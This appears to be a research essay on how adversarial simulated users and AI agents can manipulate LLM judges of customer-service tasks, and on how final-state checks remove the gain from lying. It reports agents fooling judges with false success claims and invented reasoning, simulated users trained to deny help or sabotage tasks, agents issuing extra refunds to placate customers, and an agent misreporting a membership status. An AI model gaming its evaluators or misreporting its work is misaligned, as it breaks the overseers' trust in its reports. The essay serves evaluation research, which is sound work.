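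In both tests, the model could escape by changing its answers. An agent has no such escape if the simulated user denies every success and the judge believes every denial. This is closer to another case Egashira and colleagues describe, in which a checker rejects everything in one subject area, so the model receives no useful signal there and its progress stalls. The faulty rules in these experiments stayed the same, but a simulated user still in training could make matters worse by finding new denials whenever the agent learned to get around the old ones.

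If the agent can influence the verdict, it may learn to do so. It might read the updated order record back to the customer before closing, so that the judge has evidence if the customer denies the update. That would be useful with real customers too. But the agent might also learn that complaints stop when it offers a voucher or issues a second refund, and an outcome judge that scores customer satisfaction could reward that as well.

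## Why judges that read the conversation believe the user

A false denial earns a reward only if the judge accepts it, which depends partly on what the judge can see. Every outcome judge sees the dialogue, and some also see the tool log, the agent's policy or a description of the task. Bodhwani and colleagues used two judges. One, which they call the gate, also sees the tool calls and the customer's goal. It plays an operations supervisor deciding whether an agent is safe to release, and it scores policy compliance first, then whether the agent resolved the task. The other, a satisfaction rater, plays a shopper and reads only the spoken turns.

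A tool log may also be incomplete. Advani built small text classifiers to detect false success and cut each tool result in their input to 300 characters. An order record with an address, several items and a payment history can be longer than that, so a judge given such a shortened log might see that the agent called the return tool but not that the order's status changed.

### Why a complaint is usually good evidence

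In ordinary life, customers know whether they got help, and those who did seldom deny it. In a hypothetical example, an agent fails in 100 of 1,000 conversations, and customers complain after 90% of the failures and 2% of the successes. That makes 90 justified complaints and 18 unjustified ones, so a judge that believed every complaint would be correct for 83% of them.

Now suppose we replace these customers with simulated users who always complain. Only 100 of their 1,000 complaints are justified, so the same judge is right 10% of the time. The complaints may be worded exactly as before. Users now complain more often after getting help, but nobody can tell that from a single transcript.

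The simulated user usually cannot see the order, so its claim that the task failed is based on no more information than its thanks would have been. A judge given only the label "user" cannot infer this.

### One return with three endings

Suppose the agent has registered the kettle return correctly and told the customer so. The last entry in the tool log is the updated order record, which matches the goal state. The conversation can then end in three ways:

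| Customer's ending | Evidence in the dialogue | Evidence in the full tool log | State check |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Great, thanks. Bye." | The agent claims success and the customer agrees | Return registered | Pass |
| Stop marker with no message | The agent claims success and nobody objects | Return registered | Pass |
| "You never set up a return. What a waste of time." | The agent claims success and the customer denies it | Return registered | Pass |

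A judge with only the dialogue may reasonably side with a customer who denies that the return was made, because agents do claim to have finished work they never did. A judge with the full log doesn't need to rely on either side's account. If it passes the conversation that ends in thanks but fails the one that ends in denial, the difference must come from the customer's message or from random variation in the judge's answers.

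A user's thanks or satisfaction can also mislead a judge. Bodhwani and colleagues describe a customer who wanted all pending T-shirt orders changed to a purple one in size S. The agent reported that both changes were complete, but it had left one pending order unchanged, so the task had failed. The customer ended the conversation satisfied. The gate and the satisfaction rater each gave the conversation 7 out of 7, and a human panel gave it 5.5. In another conversation, an airline customer warmly thanked the agent for a rebooking that did not match the request. The satisfaction rater again gave 7, but GPT-5.4, acting as the gate, gave 1. Both errors could be detected from the tool log.

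### Satisfaction and success

The three people on the human panel rated 150 conversations without knowing the outcomes. They saw only what the customer would have seen. Of the 40 conversations they rated as satisfying, 23 (57.5%) had failed. The failure rate in the whole sample was 57.3%, so the panel's satisfaction ratings didn't help to tell whether the agent had done the task.

Bodhwani and colleagues also report the AUC, the chance that a rater scores a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure. A coin toss would get 0.5 and a perfect rater 1. The panel got 0.44. On a larger set of about 3,700 conversations, the satisfaction rater got 0.49 and the gate 0.73. Of the conversations the gate accepted, 20.0% had failed, compared with 40.2% of the whole set.

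Bodhwani and colleagues conclude that a judge's access to evidence matters more than its capability. That is plausible, but the two judges also answered different questions. The satisfaction rater's prompt told it to disregard what happened behind the scenes, so the comparison does not show how much the tool log alone contributed.

They gave simulated users six personalities, including an anxious customer and a sceptical negotiator. Agents succeeded 38% of the time with each of these two, but the satisfaction rater's average scores for them differed by 1.2 points on the seven-point scale. A sour customer can evidently lower the score even when agents succeed just as often. But personality affected the whole conversation, including how the agent replied, and these users were not told to deny that the agent had finished the task.

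### Experiments on false success

Most controlled experiments on this kind of judge test the opposite error, in which the judge marks a failed task as successful. Advani gave five judge models 295 conversations from τ²-bench, including real successes as well as failures that the agent had presented as successes. The AUCs below measure how well three of the judges told these two groups apart.

| What the judge received | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Llama 3.3 70B |
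|---|---|---|---|
| Full conversation and tool log | 0.488 | 0.576 | 0.530 |
| The same, without the agent's closing message | 0.521 | 0.640 | 0.534 |
| The same, with a checklist of completion criteria | 0.494 | 0.576 | 0.538 |
| The same, with an instruction to go turn by turn | 0.458 | 0.590 | 0.500 |
| Only the user's requests and the tool log | 0.545 | 0.605 | 0.479 |
| Full conversation, tool log and task specification | 0.529 | 0.632 | 0.528 |

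The task specification listed the actions the agent was supposed to take, and the agent never saw this list. The specification improved Claude's score by about 0.06 and GPT-4o's by 0.04, but did not improve Llama's. The two other judges, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, did no better. All five models date from 2024 or 2025, so current models may do better.

Advani's explanation is that the judges relied on the agent's confident closing language. Deleting the closing message improved the scores of four of the five judges. In another test, GPT-4o rewrote closing messages in which agents had admitted failure so that they claimed success, while the tool logs stayed the same. As judges, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each changed their verdict in 11 of 45 conversations. So a false closing message can outweigh the tool log about a quarter of the time, at least when the agent writes it.

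*Gaming the Judge* (2026) altered the agent's written reasoning instead, in 800 records of agents using websites, and left the actions and screenshots unchanged. In one example, the task was to book a hot spring package from March 30, but the agent clicked March 31. When the reasoning was rewritten to state that the agent had selected March 30, the judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, changed its verdict from failure to success. Inventing progress in this way raised the share of failed attempts that GPT-4o and GLM-4.1V judged successful by 20 to 30 percentage points. A more confident style with no new claims raised it by only 5 to 10 points.

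Li found no such effect with code. The judges read a software issue and an agent's patch (its proposed change to the code). They judged each of 2,100 patches alone, with the agent's own final message, and with a message the same agent had written about another issue. Adding the agent's own message changed the acceptance rate for failed patches by −1.5 points for Gemini 3.5 Flash, −0.5 for GPT-5 mini and +0.6 for GPT-6 Sol. None of these changes was distinguishable from zero.

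The difference may have several causes. Li used newer judges and real closing messages, whereas the messages in Advani's rewriting test were deliberately false. A patch is also the finished work, while a customer-service judge has to reconstruct the result from a series of tool calls. If this last difference is the reason, a customer's closing words should influence a judge most when the outcome is hard to see.

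### What this implies for a false denial

These experiments show that judges often accept a statement that the actions in the log contradict. That weakness could help a lying customer as much as a lying agent. If a judge cannot tell from the log whether a refund went through, it cannot use the log to refute a customer who denies it. Still, the kettle return may be an easier case than Advani's, because the judge has to find one successful tool call, whereas detecting a false success often means noticing that a call is missing.

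The preference for confident agents does not carry over, and it may even work against the lying user. When the kettle agent writes that the return is registered, it uses the kind of language that led Advani's judges towards judging the task a success. The customer then contradicts it in equally plain words and speaks last. None of these experiments shows which of the two a judge would believe.

In *Gaming the Judge*, invented facts influenced the judges more than tone did. A denial like "I've just checked my account and order 4471 still says delivered" may therefore be more convincing than an angrier message with no details. The simulated customer has no account to check, but a judge can't tell that without the tool log.

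### Whether models give way when a user objects

Other experiments vary what the user says, but they test the model the user is arguing with. In *Challenging the Evaluator*, Kim and Khashabi (2025) had eight models answer multiple-choice questions, then showed each model a different answer with reasoning to support it. The models switched to the new answer 56.1% of the time when it came as a user's reply, and chose it 43.6% of the time when they compared the two answers side by side as a judge. When the original answer was correct, acting as a judge reduced the rate at which models chose the new answer from 45% to 31% on average.

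A bare assertion changed the models' answers more often than an argument did. When the user wrote only "The answer should be C", the models switched answers 84.5% of the time, and 75.7% of the time when they had been right. This resembles a customer who declares that nothing was done. However, Kim and Khashabi never showed the bare assertion to a model acting as judge, so it is unclear how much of the effect would remain.

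Models differ widely in how easily they yield to users. *Correction or Manipulation?* (Basta, Haghighi and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models with simulated users who pushed them towards wrong answers in some conversations and right ones in others. The two GPT-6 models gave up a correct answer in at most 25% of conversations under any kind of pressure. The three Ministral models did so in 53 to 81%, DeepSeek-V3.2 in 55 to 97%, and Llama 3.3 70B in 96 to 100%. Forceful wording added little, and made the GPT-6 models less likely to yield. Citing a textbook that the model could not look up made five of the seven more likely to yield than plain disagreement did. This is another reason to expect a specific false complaint to sway a judge more than an angry one.

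Basta and colleagues then gave the models a record to rely on. Each model played a support agent that could change an account's email address only if a system message confirmed the customer's identity. Users whose identity was unconfirmed pressured the agent by claiming authority, repeating themselves or citing sources. In scenarios that the models handled correctly without pressure, five of the seven made no unauthorized changes in 960 conversations each and still made at least 98% of the authorized ones. Llama was among the five, although it had abandoned nearly every correct answer when it had no record to consult.

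The same Llama model scored close to chance as one of Advani's judges, despite having the full tool log. This is probably because Advani's judges had to work out from a long log what the agent they were judging should have done and whether it had done it, while the support agent had the deciding fact in one line and a rule that this line settled the case. An outcome judge may therefore resist a false denial better if its prompt includes the final order record and a rule that the record overrides what either party says, but the support-agent experiment tested agents' actions, not verdicts on finished conversations.

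None of these studies kept a successful conversation and its tool log fixed while changing only the customer's complaint. A developer could run this test by adapting the tool for stress-testing judges described in *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026), in which one language model plans changes to a transcript and another makes them while keeping the conversation coherent. The tool edits the agent's messages, so the developer would need to change it to replace the customer's thanks with a false claim that the task failed, then count how many verdicts change.

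### False failures with the full log

Judges also fail a lot of correct work when nobody has a reason to lie. Li had four judges assess 1,240 customer-service conversations from τ-bench, and gave them the policy and the complete tool log. Of the conversations that the database check had passed, GPT-5 mini failed 19% and GPT-6 Sol failed 79%. The other two judges, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, each failed between 19% and 42%.

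GPT-6 Sol accepted only 7% of the failed conversations, compared with 57% for GPT-5 mini, so its rejections of successful conversations were not simply due to confusion. Li prompted the judges to assess whether the agent had followed the policy, which forbids calling a tool and writing to the customer in the same turn. One of the two agents, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, broke this rule an average of 7.4 times per successful retail conversation. GPT-6 Sol cited the rule in 31.7% of the 350 successful Claude conversations it rejected. The database check doesn't test for this rule, so some of these "false" failures reflect different definitions of success. Prompting the judges to assess only the outcome might have prevented them.

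A judge's existing error rate limits how many false failure verdicts a customer's lies can add. If a judge already fails 79% of correct conversations, the customer's denials can add at most 21 percentage points. GPT-5 mini starts at 19%, so they can add up to 81. A developer who measures only the total rate of false failure verdicts therefore can't tell how many the customer caused without also judging the same conversations with a neutral ending.

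### What sceptical instructions do

A prompt that tells the judge to be suspicious has to say whom to suspect. One of Advani's prompts warned that agents sometimes claim to have completed a task when they have not. No judge scored above 0.65 with this wording or any other. When the customer is lying, such a warning could make matters worse, because it gives the judge a reason to doubt the agent, which is telling the truth.

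*Gaming the Judge* measured both the benefit and the harm of this kind of suspicion. A prompt warning judges not to trust the agent's reasoning reduced the effect of invented progress on GPT-4o from 27 points to 18, and on o4-mini from 7.5 to 3. But when a strong warning or removing the reasoning made judges harder to fool, the share of real successes they recognized also fell by 10 to 20 percentage points. The paper concludes that these measures make judges stricter without making them better at telling real progress from fake. For an agent in training, that means more false failure verdicts, even if every customer is honest.

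Basta and colleagues tested an instruction that told the model to treat a user's word only as a reason to check again, and to change its answer only if the check supported the change. When a user claimed authority for a wrong answer, Llama gave way 11% of the time with the instruction, down from 97% without it. When the user was right, it gave way 38% of the time, down from 99%. A judge that reacted this way would dismiss most false denials, but also most complaints from customers whose agent had invented a refund.

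To separate strictness from judgement, Basta and colleagues use a measure from signal detection theory:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

For complaints, H would be the share of true complaints that the judge believes, F the share of false ones, and z the function that converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve. A judge that believes 90% of true complaints and 60% of false ones has a d′ of 1.28 − 0.25 = 1.03. If an instruction only makes this judge stricter, d′ stays the same, so when the judge believes 60% of true complaints, it still believes 22% of false ones. False complaints succeed much less often, but the judge now disbelieves 40% of true complaints instead of 10%.

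In Basta and colleagues' tests, the instruction reliably raised d′ only for Llama, and part of that gain may have come from Llama giving way almost every time before. GPT-6 Luna already distinguished well between users who were right and users who were wrong. The instruction made it yield less to both and did not improve its d′.

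## How checking the final state removes the gain from lying

An outcome judge has to decide whom to believe, so a simulated customer can gain by falsely reporting that the task failed. Checking the order's final state instead removes that gain, because the result no longer depends on what the customer says, even if the customer still lies.

### The argument in symbols

Let s be the environment state after the agent's last tool call, and u the message the customer writes after that. Writing a message does not change any record, so the episode also ends in state s. If the score S is a function V of the final state alone, then for any two closing messages u and u′

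S(u) = V(s) = S(u′)

The customer's reward, 1 − V(s), is the same whether the customer ends with "Great, thanks" or "You never set up a return." An outcome judge's score can differ between the two endings because it depends on u.

The same holds on average during gradient training. Let h be everything that happened before the closing message, and π(u | h) the probability that the user model then writes u. The reward R = 1 − V(s) is already fixed by this point. The average push that training gives the model through its closing message is

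Σ R ∇π(u | h) = R ∇ Σ π(u | h) = R ∇1 = 0

The sum is over all possible messages, and ∇ is the change in a quantity as the model's parameters change. The probabilities always add up to 1, so their sum cannot change. When the agent really fails, training still reinforces the complaint that ended the conversation. But training would have given a thank-you the same weight, and these effects cancel out over many episodes.

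Checking the final state removes the gain from lying but does not discourage it. A user model that denies getting help in 2% of successful conversations has no incentive to lie more or less often. A developer who wants honest simulated users has to penalize false reports separately.

The argument holds only if V reads nothing the user wrote and the user's words cause no later action by the agent or the user. In τ-bench, a closing message meets the second condition because the episode ends as soon as the user writes the stop marker. A denial in the middle of the conversation may not meet it, since it could persuade the agent to issue a second refund.

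V does not have to be correct to remove the gain from lying. According to Princeton's page on *τ-bench (airline, original)*, 24 of the 50 airline tasks have known grading or specification problems. But a wrong goal state causes a correct episode to fail whether the customer ends it by thanking the agent or by lying.

### The kettle figures again

In the earlier example with four simulated users, the judge accepted 60% of false denials. A state check reduces b, the chance of failing a correct episode, to zero if the goal state is right. The expected reward then falls from p + (1 − p)b to p, the rate of real failures.

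| Simulated user | Expected reward from the judge | Expected reward from the state check |
|---|---|---|
| Plain, honest | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Probing, honest | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Plain, lying | 0.64 | 0.10 |
| Probing, lying | 0.70 | 0.25 |

Under the state check, a user that lies without probing earns less than half as much as one that probes without lying, and probing adds 0.15 whether or not the user also lies. The best strategy is to look for real weaknesses, and a user that does so gains nothing by also lying.

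Checking the final state also stops the other selection methods from favouring the lie. In the group of eight successful conversations with one denial, all eight now receive a reward of 0, so the update reinforces none of them. In a prompt search, the instruction "say at the end that nothing was done" no longer raises a prompt's score, and a developer choosing among 50 user models no longer favours the one that habitually denies having been helped.

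Checking the final state also helps train the agent. Even if the customer denies every return in the same words, the check passes an agent that registered the return and fails one that only claimed to, so the agent learns to call the tool.

### Adding a state check without removing the judge

When a developer uses both methods, the protection against false reports depends on how the developer combines the scores.

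Suppose an episode passes only if the state check and the judge both pass it, so that S = V × J, where J is now the judge's verdict. In a correct episode V is 1, so the judge's verdict decides the outcome and the plain liar still gets 0.64. Requiring both to pass protects against an agent that falsely claims success, but not against a customer who falsely claims failure.

Averaging the two scores reduces the gain from lying. With equal weights, the lie adds 0.27 to the plain user's reward instead of 0.54. The total is then 0.37, still more than the honest prober's 0.25. The honest prober would get a higher reward than the plain liar only if the judge's weight fell below about 28%.

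A developer can also record the judge's verdict without letting it affect the score. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), which tests whether language models can build and improve agents, does this with 50 airline cases converted from τ²-bench. A language model judges whether the agent followed the policy, but its verdict has zero weight. If its verdicts disagree with the state check more often as the developer optimizes the simulated user, the developer can see this in the records, and the user gains nothing.

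### How τ-bench computes a score

τ-bench needs a goal state for every task. The task's author writes down the tool calls that should change the database, with their exact inputs. A program then runs these calls on a fresh copy of the starting database, and the result is the goal state. In Yao and colleagues' design the tools are ordinary Python functions, which have the same effect every time, so replaying the calls always produces the same database.

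In one of their retail tasks, a customer called Mei Davis wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If she can do only one of these, she prefers whichever saves her more money, and she wants to know the savings both ways. The author's list contains one change, a return of the water bottle with the refund going to her credit card. It also contains two figures the agent has to tell her, "54.04" and "41.64".

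After the conversation, the program compares the final database with the goal state. The action term is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they differ in any way. The agent may look up as many records as it likes, in any order, because lookups leave the database unchanged. A second program searches the agent's messages for the two amounts, and the output term is 1 only if it finds both. The final score is the product:

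r = r(action) × r(output)

The output term reads only the agent's messages in the transcript. If Mei Davis wrote "You never told me how much I'd save", the program would still find both amounts in those messages. The output term therefore covers cases where the user falsely denies receiving information, which the database check cannot refute.

The search looks only for matching characters, so an agent that gave the right amounts with a wrong explanation could pass. Yao and colleagues also note that a score of 1 does not guarantee good service, because the agent might have registered the return without asking for confirmation. Both errors make the agent look better than it was, so they don't help a customer who wants it to fail.

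Sharma and colleagues used this kind of scoring in their adversarial search and found that a user can still make an agent fail when lying at the end doesn't improve the user's score. On retail tasks, Kimi K2.6 succeeded in 55% of single attempts with a standard user and 27% with an optimized one. Gemini 3.8 Flash fell from 59% to 38%, and GPT-5.4 nano from 27% to 24%. The difficult users that Shim and colleagues wrote by hand had less effect on the two stronger agents. Kimi succeeded 41 to 49% of the time with these users, and Gemini 54 to 62%.

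The search could improve its instructions by telling the user to reveal information later, press the agent on requirements it had not yet met, or ask for corrections after a wrong step. These tactics all work by changing what the agent does. They do not show that the state check prevented lying, because Sharma and colleagues did not run the same search with a judge's score instead.

### τ²-bench and the checks that read the conversation

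In τ²-bench's telecom domain, the environment state includes both the customer's simulated phone and the company's records. Barres and colleagues built the tasks from small faults. Each fault comes with functions that create it, tool calls that fix it, and assertions, short programs that test whether the final state has a required property. Before accepting a task, they checked automatically that the fixes satisfied the assertions and that the problem remained until every fix was applied.

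In the task with airplane mode and the badly seated SIM card, the only assertion is that the phone's service is connected. If the customer reseats the card, sees a full signal, and then writes that there is still no signal, the episode passes anyway because the assertion checks the phone's state.

The phone also makes the lie easier to identify. When the user model reseats the card, the tool returns a status bar showing an excellent signal, and the log records that result. The developer can then see that the model had the correct information just before it wrote the opposite. In contrast, a retail customer who denies that a refund was made may not know whether it was.

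τ²-bench has five kinds of check, and each task can use any selection of them:

| Check | What it reads | What decides | Can a false closing message change the result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database check | The final database | A program | No |
| Status assertion | Properties of the final state, including the phone | A program | No |
| Communication check | The agent's messages | A program | No |
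| Action matching | Tool calls made during the episode | A program | No |
| Natural-language assertion | The history of the conversation | A language model | Yes |

A natural-language assertion is a sentence such as "the agent diagnosed the cause of the issue". A grader has to read the conversation to decide whether it is true, so the customer's last message can influence the verdict. In Barres and colleagues' notation, the "state" includes the message history as well as the databases, so a score can be a function of the final state and still depend on what the customer wrote. The argument above holds only if V depends on just the databases and the phone.

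The telecom tasks use only status assertions. Sierra, the benchmark's developer, says that every completed task leaves a measurable trace in the environment, which lets researchers score agents without a language model. This is true of telecom, but for the airline tasks it depends on the version, even though both versions use the benchmark's name. *AppSci-Bench* describes the published score as the database check multiplied by the communication check. Inspect Evals' *Tau2*, a version in a public collection of AI tests, also uses a grading model for goals written in ordinary language, and an airline episode passes only if all of them are met. This is the V × J arrangement, so a developer who rewarded a user with that score would again let the user gain from false reports.

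*DUMA-Bench* (2026), a test of agent security in which the user also has tools, scores mainly with assertions on the environment. Where it uses natural-language assertions, GPT-4o reads the full record of the episode and must confirm that every expected outcome was satisfied. A false complaint from the user can change GPT-4o's judgment but not the results of the environment assertions.

*UniACE* (2026), a framework for comparing agents across benchmarks, gives a language model judge the conversation from a τ-bench task and a description of the expected result. The judge returns 1 or 0. One of its rules counts a request for a transfer to a human representative as rejecting the customer, but doesn't make clear whose request this means. If it includes the customer's, a simulated user could cause a correct refund to be scored as a failure just by asking for a person, without lying.

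A consistent judge can be a poor substitute for a state check even when nobody is trying to mislead it. Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, ran 2,160 airline and retail episodes from τ²-bench and scored them with both a judge and the state check. When the judge read an episode a second time, it gave the same verdict in 98.2% of cases, but it agreed with the benchmark's own scoring in only 56.2%.

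Im also tested a much simpler check, based only on whether the task called for a database change and whether the agent made one. Human annotators had confirmed 11 episodes in which the agent made a forbidden change, such as cancelling a reservation when the policy did not allow it. The simple check caught all 11, while the main judge passed at least 10. A stronger judge caught all 11 when it was also given the policy, but it then marked most correct episodes as failures.

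This check tests only whether the agent made some change. It doesn't use the dialogue, so a lie at the end can't affect it, and it takes the task's author less work than specifying a full goal state. But it would pass an agent that refunded a kettle to the wrong card, so an adversarial user rewarded through it would have no reason to look for mistakes in the details.

### RL-ADA, where the adversary earns reward for wrong tool calls

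*RL-ADA* (Narayanan, Rajgarhia and Mukherji, 2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter adversarial bank customer and a 3-billion-parameter support agent against each other. Each customer had a hidden reason for calling, and the agent had to choose among six tools, such as disputing a charge or transferring the call to a human. A fixed table assigned each of 78 possible reasons to one tool.

The customer's reward had four terms:

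R(customer) = format + realism + concealment + misrouting

The format term rewarded ordinary language instead of code, and the realism term rewarded sounding like a real customer. The concealment term penalized directly naming the reason for the call. The main term, misrouting, was positive if the agent called the wrong tool and negative if it called the right one.

A program can score misrouting by comparing the tool the agent called with the tool the table lists for the hidden reason. This checks an action instead of a final database, but the same argument applies. After a correct call, the customer could not earn the misrouting reward by saying it had received no help. Claiming to have wanted something else would not work either, because the scenario had fixed the reason in advance.

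The agent's reward still contained a judge's opinion:

R(agent) = format + tool + environment + ending

| Term | What it rewarded or penalized |
|---|---|
| Format | +0.5 for a valid message with a reasoning field, −3.0 for an unreadable one |
| Tool | +1.0 for the right tool, −1.0 for the wrong one, −1.5 for an invented one |
| Environment | Rule-based points for each step, plus a closing score from a judge, limited to between −2 and +2 |
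| Ending | +1.0 for ending the call after the full sequence of steps |

The agent also lost 1.2 points for not verifying the customer's identity and 1.8 for not calling the tool the request needed. By moving the judge from +2 to −2, a false complaint could lower the agent's score by as much as 4 points, twice the difference between the right and wrong tool in the tool term. The customer got no reward for this, so training gave it no reason to lie, but an accidental false complaint could still mislead the agent.

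Narayanan and colleagues compared their judge with GPT-4o-mini on 38 conversations. Their judge was almost as good at detecting whether the agent had resolved the request, scoring 0.807 compared with 0.821 for GPT-4o-mini, on a scale where 1 is perfect. They did not report how their judge responded to customers who falsely denied receiving help.

The two models then played five matches of 180 conversations each. Between matches, one of the models trained on its recent conversations, 70% of them failures, while the other stayed fixed. The results are averages over two runs.

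| Match | Model trained since the previous match | Agent's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Neither | 0.59 |
| 2 | Agent | 0.68 |
| 3 | Customer | 0.56 |
| 4 | Agent | 0.64 |
| 5 | Customer | 0.62 |

The agent's win rate rose each time the agent trained and fell each time the customer trained. Narayanan and colleagues caution that differences below about 0.10 indicate only the direction of a change. The only larger change is the fall of 0.12 between the second and third matches, so most of the evidence that the customer became a stronger adversary comes from one round of training.

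On a separate test of 12 fixed scenarios, the agent's choice of tool improved from 75% correct to 100%. The share of scenarios that passed every requirement rose from 25% to 50%, or from three scenarios to six. Passing required a total reward of at least 2.0, which includes the judge's score, so tool choice is the cleaner measure. The share of outright failures stayed at 33%. By the end, these came from procedure and the quality of the conversation, not from the choice of tool.

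The trained customer learned to hide its request among realistic details such as merchant names and amounts. Of roughly 50 opening messages per match, the number stating the request directly rose from 25 in the first match to 37 in the third, while the number of vague ones fell from 25 to 13. This is the expected result of a reward for confusing the agent before it acts. However, the count covered only opening messages, so it would not have shown false complaints at the end. There was also no second customer trained on the judge's score, so the results can't show that the choice of reward made the difference.

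Some of the failures are debatable. In one call, the agent was supposed to use the tool for disputing a charge, but the customer said only that they might have accidentally ordered two drinks, or that there could be some confusion with the payment. The agent transferred the call to a human, as a careful bank clerk might have done, and was scored as having failed. A rule-based score prevents the customer from inventing a failure afterwards, but it can still reward the customer for making a request so unclear that nobody could have known what they wanted.

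### Thinkingbox

State checks also work on a larger scale. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test environment called Thinkingbox and a benchmark of 507 tasks in retail, travel, car insurance and two kinds of internal company support. In 477 of the tasks, the score depends only on the final records and on side effects, meaning the lasting changes the agent made along the way. In the other 30, half in travel and half in a bank's internal support, a language model also checks the agent's final response, for example to make sure it did not reveal confidential information.

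Each task has m checks, and the episode passes only if every one returns 1:

V = c₁ × c₂ × … × cₘ

The main check compares the final database with the goal state, first as a whole and then field by field. It detects wrong values, missing changes and extra ones, such as a duplicate ticket. If an agent believes a user who falsely denies receiving a refund and issues a second one, the extra change would fail an episode that had been correct. Telecom assertions in τ²-bench can be less strict, because an unnecessary change affects the score only if an assertion tests for it.

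Thinkingbox's simulated user has no tools, cannot see the records and cannot end the conversation. The conversation stops when the agent ends it or after the user has sent ten follow-up messages. If the user kept insisting, up to that limit, that nothing had been done, the same checks would run and correct records would still pass. But the agent would have had up to ten chances to give in and change the records, whereas a τ-bench agent has none if the user lies in the last message.

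The benchmark does not test this, because its simulated user is cooperative and has instructions to say "Thanks, that solves it" once the agent has met the user's need. The simulated user still makes mistakes. In an audit of 19,390 follow-up messages, two language models flagged 6.3% as containing a contradiction or an unsupported claim that mattered to the task. Two people reviewed 60 of the flagged messages and confirmed only about half. On the 477 tasks, such an error can affect the score only if it changes what the agent does.

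The state check also caught many failures that looked like successes. Across 12 agents, 79,853 attempts failed. In 67% of these, the agent had changed some record, received no error from its last tool call and ended the conversation normally, so a scoring method that relied on these signs would have passed them.

Li and colleagues trained agents with the same score as the reward, on tasks that were not in the benchmark. Qwen3.8-27B's success rate rose from 51.7% to 60.8%, slightly above GPT-6 Astra's 58.3%. So a score that ignores the customer's opinion can be good enough to train an agent, at least when customers are cooperative.

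Li and colleagues acknowledge a drawback of ignoring the customer. On the 477 tasks, an agent that makes the right changes but describes them wrongly still passes. If the kettle agent registered the return and then told the customer that the shop had refused it, the customer would have good reason to complain, but the score would still be 1. τ-bench's output term can catch some of these errors because it is computed from the agent's messages, and the customer's words still don't affect the score.

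## Failures an adversarial user can still cause, and the rules against them

A state check doesn't use the customer's messages, but the agent has to act on them. If they lead the agent to change the wrong record, or to change nothing, the episode fails and an adversarial simulated user earns its reward. Some of these failures expose a real weakness in the agent, while others happen because the customer made the task impossible.

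The quickest way for a user to make a task impossible is to end the conversation. If the kettle customer writes, "Hi, I'd like to return a kettle," and adds the stop marker to the same message, the order never reaches the goal state, so S is 0 and the customer's reward is 1. In the earlier example, the honest prober got 0.25 and the most successful liar got 0.70 from the judge. Leaving gives a reward of 1 on every task that requires a change to the records, but 0 on tasks where the agent should refuse, because there an unchanged database is correct. A developer who replaces the judge with a state check but sets no rules for the user's conduct may therefore end up with a customer who leaves immediately. SEAD, by Dai and colleagues, avoids this by not training the model that speaks as the owner.

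### How a user can spoil the record

Ending the conversation early can look innocent. In an example from Shim and colleagues, an airline customer supplied every detail of a booking from Dallas to Newark. The agent listed the details and asked the customer to confirm them. The customer told it to go ahead and ended the conversation in the same message, so the agent had no turn left to book the flight.

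A customer can also stay and stall, or withhold something the agent needs, such as which of two cards should receive the refund. Shim and colleagues stopped each conversation after 30 agent steps. On τ-bench, GPT-4.1 nano failed by running out of steps in 14% of conversations with cooperative customers and 31% with customers who kept wandering off the subject. The step limit was probably not the main problem, though. When Shim and colleagues raised it to 50 on MultiWOZ, a set of tasks about booking restaurants, hotels and transport, the agent still succeeded in only 12.6% of conversations with wandering customers, compared with 22.5% with cooperative ones.

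Impatient customers can cause an agent to give up on a task it could have done. In a trial of 240 τ-bench conversations per customer type, GPT-4.1 mini transferred cooperative customers to a human 17 times and impatient customers 87 times. Shim and colleagues then removed the transfer tool from their main experiments, along with the eight tasks where a transfer was the right answer.

An agent can still respond to a false denial in the middle of a conversation, unlike one at the end. Suppose the agent has registered the kettle return, and the customer writes, "You still haven't set up my return." If the shop's tool accepts only orders marked "delivered", a second call fails and does no harm. But an agent that cancels the return to start again, or offers store credit as compensation, may spoil a correct record. The looping callers in *EVA-Bench* caused the same kind of damage when the agent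 repeated a change and the database no longer matched the goal state.

Users with their own tools can corrupt the state being scored without the agent's help. In τ²-bench's telecom domain, the user can change settings on the phone whose final state decides the score. After the agent has talked the user through a repair, the user could turn airplane mode back on and leave. The episode would then fail the status assertion because the phone had no service, even though the agent had done everything right.

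Barres and colleagues designed their user to use tools only when the agent asks. That is a reasonable safeguard for an ordinary user, but a model trained to make the agent fail could learn to ignore it. Another of the benchmark's checks, action matching, tests whether the required repair steps occurred anywhere in the episode, so the agent would still get credit for a repair that the user later undid, but also for one that the agent itself undid by mistake. A developer could instead run the status assertions after every tool call and keep the results, which would show when the phone started working and whose action broke it again.

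### When a lie is a fair test

A mid-conversation lie is a fair test if an agent that follows its policy and uses its tools well could still reach the goal state. The kettle customer's denial meets this standard because the agent can look up order 4471, see "return requested", and say so. Real customers also misremember and exaggerate, and an agent that pays a second refund without checking the order has a weakness the developer should know about.

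Some τ-bench tasks include such lies on purpose. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) describes an airline customer whose flight was delayed and who falsely claims to be a Gold member to get more compensation. GPT-5, acting as the agent, looked up the customer and found a regular membership. It then transferred the case to a human colleague with a summary that began "Gold member". The colleague could have paid compensation the customer was not entitled to.

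The lie was fair and the agent did fail, but the benchmark scored the episode as a success because the agent had made the required lookup and left the database unchanged. Cao and colleagues call this a corrupt success: the agent reaches the correct final state while breaking a rule or misinforming someone. They estimate that 27 to 78% of the successes they examined were corrupt, depending on the agent and the domain. A state check therefore gives an adversarial user no reason to look for this kind of weakness, however serious.

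A lie is unfair if it concerns something the agent cannot check. The telecom agent has no tool that reads the customer's phone. If the customer says that airplane mode is off when it is on, the agent can ask the customer to check the status bar again, but it still has to rely on the same customer's report. The phone stays broken, so even a perfect agent fails the task.

Customers also decide what they want. If the kettle customer first chooses the original card, then asks for store credit, and the policy allows it, a good agent makes the change. The episode then fails because the goal state still specifies the card. The customer has switched to a task other than the one the developer is scoring, without lying about any record.

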